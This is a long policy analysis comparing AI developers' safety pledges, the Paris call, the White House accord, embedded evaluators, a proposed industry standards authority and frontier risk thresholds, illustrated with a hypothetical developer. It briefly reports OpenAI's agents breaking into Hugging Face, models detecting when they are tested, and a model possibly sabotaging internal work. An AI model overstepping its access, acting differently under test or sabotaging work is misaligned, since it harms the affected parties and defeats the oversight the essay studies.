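The Paris call for AI safety and security came out of Macron's meeting on 9 November 2026, which was separate from the French summit that set the Seoul deadline. Its signatories promised to work towards a common way of measuring and reporting risk, which the earlier texts mostly lacked. According to ABC Color, governments, developers and researchers are to set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, building on the work of an international network that studies how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. The evaluations will focus particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and on loss of control.

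The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Global News notes that this would let people compare different models. If Ostler and Pellew had reported their results in the same format, everybody could at least see that 20 beginners in 100 had succeeded with each model.

Comparable results would help most with promises that already depend on a comparison, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic have made about rivals' safeguards. A customer who could see both a developer's results and its rival's would have a better chance of checking these promises, though she would still need to decide how many successful beginners is too many.

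Developers also made more immediate promises to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to interrupt a model's operation, and strengthen their internal oversight. An outsider could check whether a developer has a shutdown mechanism, at least if an expert confirms it, but the reported promises include no rule for when the developer has to use it.

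According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed, as did four non-profit and research organisations, including SaferAI. Global News also counts Japan among the governments that endorsed the call, but Sabah and the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit do not list it.

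After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke in favour of more exchanges on risk assessment. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If supportive governments want to keep different approaches, a common framework may have to be limited to a common format.

Missing signatories are a bigger problem for this text than for most. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. A repository for comparing models is much less useful if it excludes Google's, and a customer who left OpenAI over a bad result might switch to a developer that reports nothing. The call remains open, so the absent governments and companies could still sign.

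Critics have mostly attacked the lack of enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews adds that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

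Customers could impose some of the missing sanctions themselves, but a missing timetable is harder for them to supply. The Seoul deadline was at least a date that everyone knew. Without such a date, a developer that has put nothing in the repository by next November could say that the signatories are still discussing the format, and its customers would have trouble agreeing on when to stop accepting that explanation.

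### Principles to judge by

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are the least useful for identifying a breach. They grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September, followed by confidential discussions organised by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit. The ten principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always keeping humans in control, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

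LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and says it is unclear how far the principles bind them. His list is incomplete and doesn't mention Meta or xAI. According to the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles offer human values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". They are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

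People could judge Ostler's choices against the joint commitments, but they would probably reach the same verdicts as before. The hospital's buyer, who thinks two weeks of testing made the model safe enough, would say Ostler had designed it to be safe, and the risk officer would disagree. If a developer announced that it would let a model run beyond human control, both could point to the principle it had broken, but they would hardly have needed a principle to object.

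The principles might have more influence on later texts. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November. Ten agreed principles could give negotiators a starting point, as the Seoul text did for the companies that then had to write frameworks.

### Several joint texts at once

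Put side by side, the five texts differ most in whom they cover and what outsiders can check.

| Text | Developers that signed | Notable absentees | What outsiders can check | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Common standards promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Twenty, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Whether a framework is public and covers the agreed subjects | Each company | To take account of emerging ones; 27 governments promised shared thresholds separately |
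| EU code, safety chapter, July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and others | Meta | Published summaries; the AI Office sees much more | Each company, under the AI Office's supervision | The code is meant to serve until formal European standards exist |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Whether each company has met the dates for its team, auditor and board committee | Not addressed | "Minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027 |
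| Paris call, November 2026 | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Public information about risks, and later the shared repository | Not settled | A common evaluation framework and reporting format, without a date |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Meta and xAI are not among those named | Very little | Not addressed | None reported |

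Among the large developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row. A customer comparing OpenAI with Google can use the Seoul text, the EU code and the accord, but not the Paris call. A customer comparing Microsoft with Meta can use only the Seoul text. The Seoul text covers the most developers, so it is the industry's closest thing to a shared rule, but under it twenty companies set their own limits.

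Signing several texts does give a developer more promises to keep. The White House accord commits OpenAI and Anthropic to outside audits but doesn't require them to publish the findings. Under the Paris call, they agreed to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive. If one of them kept its auditor's whole report secret, it would comply with the accord but might break its Paris promise. The risk officer could cite the Paris call, since a company that makes two promises has to keep the stricter one. The company would probably answer that the whole report was sensitive, and she couldn't check that without reading it.

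## The view that a common judge can stand in for common rules

The bank's risk officer wouldn't need to see a developer's secret audit report if someone she trusted had read it and would tell her whether the developer had kept its word. On this view, Ostler's customers have to agree on who decides whether testing was "adequate", and then act on the decision, without having to agree on what the word means. Agreeing on a judge may be much easier than agreeing on a definition. The bank and the hospital chain would have to argue over every doubtful word in a common definition, but they could choose a judge once, before any dispute, when neither knew whose side the judge would take.

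### A judge who cannot make anyone pay

The model by Milgrom and colleagues gives this view its theoretical support. Traders meet in pairs, no pair meets twice, and nobody can see how a partner treated anyone else. In a made-up example, two honest traders earn 1 each, while a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 3 and the partner makes a loss. A cheat's next partner won't know what he did, so he loses nothing by cheating, and everyone cheats.

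The model then adds a judge, who has no power to force anyone to pay. Each trade now has six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. Either can complain to the judge, at a cost, but only if he paid for the enquiry at the start.
4. The judge finds out what happened. If an honest trader has complained about a cheat, the judge awards him damages.
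5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and reports it to anyone who asks in future.

Traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, which gives a cheat a reason to pay. Suppose the fee is 0.2 and a trader values money from his next trade at eight-tenths of money now. His future trades, at 0.8 each after the fee, are worth 3.2 to him today, so he will pay any judgment that costs him less than that. Cheating earned him an extra 2, so a judgment that costs him more than 2 leaves him worse off than if he had been honest. In general, the system works if

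(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

Here Q is the fee, δ is the discount factor as before, α is what a cheat earns, J is the damages and C is the cost of complaining. Paying J costs the cheat f(J), which may be more than J if, for example, he has to sell land to raise the money. The condition includes f(C) because nobody would complain if the damages were worth less than C.

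The rule in the third step gives traders a selfish reason to check each other's records. A trader who skips the check can't complain later, so his partner can safely cheat him. If everyone follows the system, nobody cheats, the judge never hears a case, and traders pay only the fee.

The judge turns a disputed act into a yes-or-no fact that strangers can use. A stranger only needs to know whether a trader has an unpaid judgment, not whom he has dealt with or what happened. Even a stranger who thinks the judge made a mistake does better to avoid a trader with an unpaid judgment, because that trader expects everyone to refuse him tomorrow however he behaves today, and so has no reason to be honest.

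This applies only partly to Ostler. If the hospital's buyer thinks a judge was wrong to condemn two weeks of testing, she has little reason to expect Ostler's models to get worse. She might still leave if she wants the same judge to protect her in a case she cares about more, much as Hadfield and Weingast's buyers enforce a rule they partly disagree with.

If customers defer to the judge, they share a verdict, which could make cheating unprofitable in the earlier example, where a boycott needed eight of ten customers.

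But Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge can tell perfectly whether somebody cheated. Cheating is one of only two moves in their game, so the judge never has to decide whether a doubtful delivery counts. Their model shows that traders with a judge don't need to know about each other's deals, but not that they can do without a shared definition of honesty. If Milgrom and colleagues have the history right, the historical judges they describe also applied a code that merchants shared across many places, so those judges did not replace common rules.

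Milgrom and colleagues' main historical example is the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues also say that merchants caught cheating at the fairs were jailed. This evidence weakens the claim that reputation was enough to make merchants obey a judge. It does less to weaken the idea that strangers can use a judge's verdict, since they can use a verdict from a public court as easily as one from a private judge.

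### Putting a safety pledge before the judge

If Ostler's customers had such a judge, the hospital's buyer would check for unresolved findings against Ostler before renting a model. If the judge ruled that two weeks of testing were inadequate and ordered two more months, Ostler could run the tests and clear its record, or refuse and leave the finding on its record. Ostler could no longer put off the bank by saying that its other customers were satisfied.

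The complaint is harder to reproduce. A cheated merchant goes to the judge because he expects the damages to exceed the cost of complaining. The bank would have to pay for an investigation into tests it can't see, and would win nothing. Anyone judging safety pledges would probably have to look for breaches without waiting for a complaint.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee, could serve as a common judge. The consulting firm Accenture became the first in September 2026, at Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how the company builds a model, speak directly to staff, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

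Having evaluators inside the company matters because some breaches leave no trace in the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught problems such as the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because these problems arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every use of it.

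In October Anthropic gave similar access to six people from METR, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, but it can't reveal the removed information. If a company claimed its whole audit report was too sensitive to publish, an evaluator with these rights could tell the risk officer whether to believe it.

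METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish what they find. A customer who sees no criticism from an evaluator in that tier can't tell whether it found no problems or wasn't allowed to publish the ones it found.

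### What the judge compares a developer with

Anthropic likened its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners already have the regulator's rules to apply, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also treats scope, disclosure and escalation as design questions. It recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

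*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the safety claims a developer makes. This gives the judge a definite job, but the developer still chooses the claims. If Ostler claims that qualified biologists tested its model for two weeks, an evaluator can confirm it in an afternoon, and the hospital and the bank will still disagree. If Ostler claims that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, the evaluator has to find out whether that is true, and may well try removing the model's refusals. Checking a developer's claims is therefore more useful when they describe the model rather than a procedure.

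The White House accord gives its outside auditors no level of danger to apply, so they seem more likely to end up checking procedures. An auditor could truthfully report that Ostler has an internal team that checked the monitoring on the planned dates and recorded the results. A customer might take this to mean that the model is safe, when the auditor had found only that Ostler followed its own instructions.

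Legislators can make outside audits compulsory, as in Illinois Senate Bill 315. A developer couldn't avoid a compulsory audit by declining to hire an auditor, and its customers would know that every covered competitor had to be audited too. But requiring an audit doesn't settle what the auditor looks for. An auditor who judged each developer by that developer's own framework would still fail Ostler and pass Pellew for the same conduct, unless somebody had written a minimum standard that applied to both.

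Evaluators have little to rely on when the law or contract doesn't address a question. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that there are no standards for how they work with developers or what their reports include. Test results are also hard to interpret because they may not hold outside the test setting and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) rightly separates access from evidence, since an evaluator could see everything inside Ostler and publish an opinion that nobody else can check. Customers would also need to know what the evaluator looked for, what it would have counted as a failure, and what Ostler withheld from it.

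Some evaluators have started writing standards for their own work. Several have adopted one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. SecureBio used it to disclose how it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days for the testing, but SecureBio got four, after narrowing its assessment. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

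That disclosure is more useful to customers than a statement that the evaluation was rushed, because anyone can see that SecureBio had a fifth of the recommended time. Ostler's biologists had ten business days, so the risk officer could say that they had half the recommended time. The hospital's buyer could reply that the recommendation is for independent evaluations and that "often" doesn't mean always. They would still disagree, but about a figure that neither they nor Ostler had made up for this dispute.

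### Who chooses the judge

A developer that picks its own auditor can choose one that shares its interpretation of "adequate". This doesn't require dishonesty, since auditors can sincerely disagree and Ostler would naturally prefer one who finds two weeks reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

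When Milgrom and colleagues consider corrupt judges, they focus mostly on one who extorts honest traders by threatening to report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist. They show that traders may refuse to pay him, because anyone who gives in once can expect the same demand in every later period. If a trader refuses, the judge loses fees and gains nothing by carrying out his threat. They think it is harder to stop a trader who does have an unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it. This case is closer to that of a developer with something to hide from its customers. Their judge also collects a fee from both sides of every trade, whereas Ostler would pay its auditor and the bank would pay nothing.

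In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions for independence, including that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and that no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture also has a deal with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by businesses, so it would appear to fall short of the first condition if that deal is significant. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Only a few dozen organisations do this work, so customers who insisted on a judge with no ties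 to the industry might not find one who understood it.

The signatories also want each developer to embed several evaluators and let them say where their conclusions differ. Customers would learn more from this, but might lose the single verdict they need to act together. In the example where a boycott needs eight of ten customers, suppose five follow one judge and five follow another, and each judge has an independent 0.8 chance of finding a breach. A boycott then requires both judges to find one, which happens 64 per cent of the time. The seller's expected loss falls from 32 with a single judge to 25.6, which is less than the 30 it gains, so cheating is profitable again. A panel could avoid this by deciding by majority while still publishing its members' disagreements.

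Competing judges also weaken each other's punishments. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at one of the smaller fairs and go back to Champagne, where he was still in good standing. Similarly, a developer with a bad finding from one evaluator could hire another and advertise the better result, unless customers treated the first finding as unresolved.

### A standards authority for the whole industry

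Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned something closer to a single judge. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's sources in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision. Reports summarised by Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, suggest that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports do not specify its enforcement powers.

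The authority would also define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, according to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. This could help Ostler's customers more than anything else in the plan. If the authority said that adequate testing for weapons-related abilities includes trying to remove a model's refusals, every certified auditor could apply the same test. But the authority would then be writing common rules as well as judging by them. The three companies apparently thought certified auditors would need agreed standards. They were still debating whether the authority should test models itself.

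The idea began with a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Under it, developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. The companies wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled, and the White House told them to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

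The companies have not found a common judge. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). By signing the White House accord, Meta promised to hire an outside auditor, but it might choose one that the authority had not certified. A customer comparing Meta with Google could then have two clean reports that meant different things. Meta's opposition may also keep the government from getting involved, if the White House is waiting for the industry to agree.

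Cohere's chief executive objected on other grounds, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but disputing who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with all three companies, so he has an interest in objecting, but a Cohere customer could reasonably give less weight to a verdict from a body set up by Cohere's rivals.

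The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators with securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends separating the people who define "safe" and "tested" from those who evaluate models, and using no industry money to fund the definitions. Developers could still pay for shared testing equipment. Even if Ostler paid its auditor, the auditor's interpretation of "adequate" would then come from someone Ostler didn't pay.

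### Rules made from verdicts

A judge may not need a finished standard to begin. Milgrom and colleagues say that merchants refined their code once they had a central way of resolving disputes. If a judge ruled that Ostler's two weeks of testing were inadequate because nobody had tried to remove the model's refusals, other developers that had promised adequate tests would know to try it. After a dozen such rulings, everyone might understand "adequate" in much the same way, even without a formal definition. Rules made this way would also reflect real cases, which helps when nobody knows in advance which tests will matter.

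The first developer to face each question would have had no warning, so Ostler could fairly complain that it had not known about refusals. A judge could deal with this by ordering the missing test and recording a default only if Ostler refused to run it. The merchants' system worked in much the same way, since a trader who paid his judgment kept his reputation.

A ruling is harder to extend to a developer that made a different promise. Pellew never promised adequate testing, so a judge who keeps to the developers' own words can't apply the Ostler ruling to it. The Seoul text wouldn't help much, because it lets Pellew set its own threshold. The judge could hold Pellew to the Ostler ruling anyway, but Pellew could reply that it never agreed to that rule, and customers who liked its model might accept that.

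Other developers can learn from a ruling only if the judge publishes it with reasons. Suppose an evaluator finds five of ten releases inadequate, and the developers approve publication of all five favourable reports but only one critical one. Readers will see six reports, five of them favourable, and will think the evaluator's standard for "adequate" is much more lenient than it is. METR's right to publish avoids most of this problem at Anthropic, though METR may sometimes have to remove the part that contains the reason for a ruling.

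Rulings about AI models may also go out of date faster than rulings about pepper. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a one-time certificate is unreliable for a system that changes between measurements. Two months of tests that were enough for one of Ostler's models might not be enough for the next, so customers could not rely on the earlier ruling until the judge had decided again.

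## How far the developers' frameworks differ

A judge could more easily extend the ruling on Ostler's two weeks of testing to other developers if their frameworks made similar promises. Going by the headings, many do. In December 2025 METR found that all twelve published frameworks described safeguards for released models. Nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Six frameworks (those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) contained all nine elements METR looked for.

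But METR counted whether a framework contained an element, not how much it required. Four of the developers with conditions for halting development have promised different things. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it couldn't mitigate the risk. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at its Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards. Google DeepMind can keep developing a model with dangerous abilities as long as it judges the model secure enough against theft and tampering. Anthropic would probably still count as having such conditions, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay development only in situations that depend on its competitors. These promises don't give customers a common point at which they could expect every developer to stop.

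The frameworks don't all cover the same dangers either. By METR's count, only six of the twelve include automated AI research as a risk. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, all of which a much weaker model could produce.

### Thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

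| Ability | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: without human help, exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold |
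| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological one without human help | Lower level: helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Upper level: the same help adds expected harm on a severe scale | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. New weapons: replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need |
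| Automated AI research | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: outdoes human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

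In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as based on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's as based on how much harm it adds. They used earlier versions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic documents, but their cyber comparison would be the same today because Google DeepMind has kept its wording and Anthropic hasn't restored the cyber category it dropped in version 3.0 of its policy.

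OpenAI and Google DeepMind both describe their thresholds in terms of capabilities, and both chose them to mark where severe harm becomes more likely. The companies differ mainly in when they estimate the harm. OpenAI did so when it wrote its thresholds, so it now only has to find out what a new model can do, while Google DeepMind has to estimate the harm again for each model.

Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a serious cyberattack, each success does $1 billion of damage, and a new model raises their chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. The model adds $2 billion a year to the expected damage. If only ten groups attempt such attacks, the same model adds $200 million. OpenAI would classify the model the same way in both cases, but Google DeepMind might not. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe" harm, so even an outsider who knew all these numbers couldn't tell whether the model had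 crossed Google DeepMind's threshold.

Outsiders have a better chance of judging whether a model has crossed a threshold under OpenAI's wording. A researcher who watched a model break into a well-defended system by itself would have strong evidence that it had reached the High threshold, though people could still argue about whether the system was "reasonably hardened". Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, but that a model could reach OpenAI's first.

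OpenAI gives two sets of figures for severe harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet OpenAI's legal duties in California and Europe, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Its threshold for economic damage is at least a hundred times lower, yet its second and third cyber tiers repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. The same ability can't mark the exact point at which both amounts of harm become likely, so OpenAI seems to have picked abilities it found worrying and used them for both thresholds.

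### Where the wording is closest

The three companies' frameworks are most alike on biological and chemical weapons. Their thresholds all depend on whether a model gives dangerous help to people who couldn't otherwise do much harm, so one experiment could inform all three. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 beginners succeeded at a harmless laboratory task with a model's help, compared with 5 in a similar group without it. OpenAI would have to decide whether this help was "meaningful", Anthropic whether it was significant, and Google DeepMind whether it added severe expected harm. None of them has published how many beginners would have to succeed to meet its threshold.

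The thresholds also differ slightly in the people and tasks they cover. OpenAI's High threshold covers making a weapon, while Anthropic's covers making or obtaining one and then deploying it. A model that helped only in the laboratory might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic define the people by their technical training, whereas Google DeepMind defines them by their resources, which could include a trained biologist with little money. Google DeepMind's threshold also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI is still researching how to measure those risks, and Anthropic's current thresholds no longer mention them.

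Experimenters also need a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes a new model look less dangerous. If 5 of the 100 beginners could succeed without AI, 8 with a 2023 model and 20 with the new model, the new model would quadruple the success rate without AI but multiply the 2023 rate by only two and a half.

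The wording on automated AI research contains more numbers, but the thresholds differ. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress at a company, Anthropic's policy would treat the model as having crossed its threshold, which is a doubling. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either roughly a fivefold speed-up lasting several months or a model that outdoes human research scientists, so a tripling alone would not meet it. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a tripling counts as "substantially accelerating", though it probably would count.

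The developers measure progress in different ways, which those comparisons don't account for. OpenAI looks at how long it takes to produce a new generation of models, and Anthropic looks at overall AI capabilities. Each company also measures models against its own staff. A model might be able to replace a team at Google before it could replace every researcher at Anthropic, and an outsider would need to know what those people do to tell whether it could.

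Even with that access, Anthropic has found this threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the threshold again in July to address cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing down. Anthropic wouldn't count such a case as crossing the threshold, because it wants to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration. Such a case probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's speed-up threshold or Google DeepMind's acceleration level either, since both compare the pace of progress with an earlier pace.

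### One model, several sets of duties

In August 2026, tests and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its GPT-6 Astra model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI placed the model at its Critical level in September. If other developers had trained a model with the same abilities, their frameworks would have required quite different things of them.

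Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show not only that OpenAI kept working on Astra after it reached the Critical level, but also that OpenAI did so before specifying the safeguards or that the safeguards weren't good enough. The second charge would be hard to prove, because the framework gives little idea of how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic's review, criticises the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying any level of assurance.

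The promise to halt may also have weaker legal backing than OpenAI's other promises. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets California's requirement to publish a framework and comply with it. That framework's top cyber tier describes the same ability as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold but does not include the instruction to halt. OpenAI still makes approval for continued development depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which it judges itself. If OpenAI ignored the stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework, most of the punishment might have to come from its customers.

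Google DeepMind would first have to decide whether its version of Astra added severe expected harm. It would almost certainly say yes, since a model that can break into many critical systems unaided would greatly help attackers. But Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for releases outside Google. While it worked on those safeguards, it could keep training the model and let its own employees use it, provided it had protected the model well enough against theft.

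For a model with this cyber ability, Google DeepMind recommends security measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but thinks automated defences could limit the damage, so stronger security probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. OpenAI's framework separates High from Critical cyber abilities, whereas Google DeepMind covers both with one level and one recommendation.

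Before releasing the model, Google DeepMind would need a safety case, a written argument that it had reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. In that argument, Google DeepMind could conclude that its release would add little risk if a model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards was already public. OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases could have a similar effect. Under either framework, a rival's reckless release could make the developer's own release acceptable.

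Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a model's cyber ability wouldn't directly trigger any of its provisions. Anthropic would still have to publish a risk analysis if it released a model significantly more capable than any it had already analysed. Other provisions would apply if the company relied heavily on the model internally and the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. It has signed the EU code, which requires it to consider cyberattacks, so the lack of a threshold in its own policy doesn't show that Anthropic ignores the danger.

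Suppose each of the three companies discovered this ability halfway through training, then kept training for another month before deciding what safeguards a model like this needs. OpenAI would have broken its promise. Google DeepMind would have kept its promise if it had secured the model, and Anthropic's policy wouldn't have required it to stop. If the bank's risk officer thinks any developer should stop here, she can quote OpenAI's framework against OpenAI but not against the other two.

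Meta's answer might depend on whether another developer had already released a comparable model. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. With Astra already available, Meta could argue that its own equally capable model didn't uniquely enable any of them.

xAI has a framework with numerical thresholds, which should be easier for outsiders to check than an estimate of harm. But it describes these as thresholds that xAI "may utilize", so ignoring them might not be a breach. METR also found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework, but none for halting development, so xAI could presumably have kept training.

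None of METR's twelve frameworks comes from a Chinese developer. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but METR still listed it among the signatories without a framework in December 2025. Customers judging how it handled a model like Astra would have had only the Seoul text to go on, which lets Zhipu set the threshold itself.

### When the duties begin

A developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers do, so a promise about "deployment" can take effect at different times depending on whether it covers internal use. Google DeepMind judges internal use by its purpose, and counts it as high-risk if it could enable a severe threat. Its examples are automating AI research and building internal security systems. For models with High cyber ability, OpenAI goes by scale and requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before "large-scale internal deployment".

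If five of a developer's engineers used a new model to automate AI research, this would be high-risk use under Google DeepMind's definition but probably not large-scale use under OpenAI's. If a thousand employees used the same model to summarise meetings, this would probably be large-scale use but not high-risk use. Anthropic's policy depends more on how the model compares with earlier ones. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

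Google DeepMind normally assesses a new model's dangerous abilities before first releasing it outside the company. But it may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate internal body accepts the remaining risk. A customer who heard that Google DeepMind tests its models before release might not realise that some outsiders could already be using a model that hasn't been assessed.

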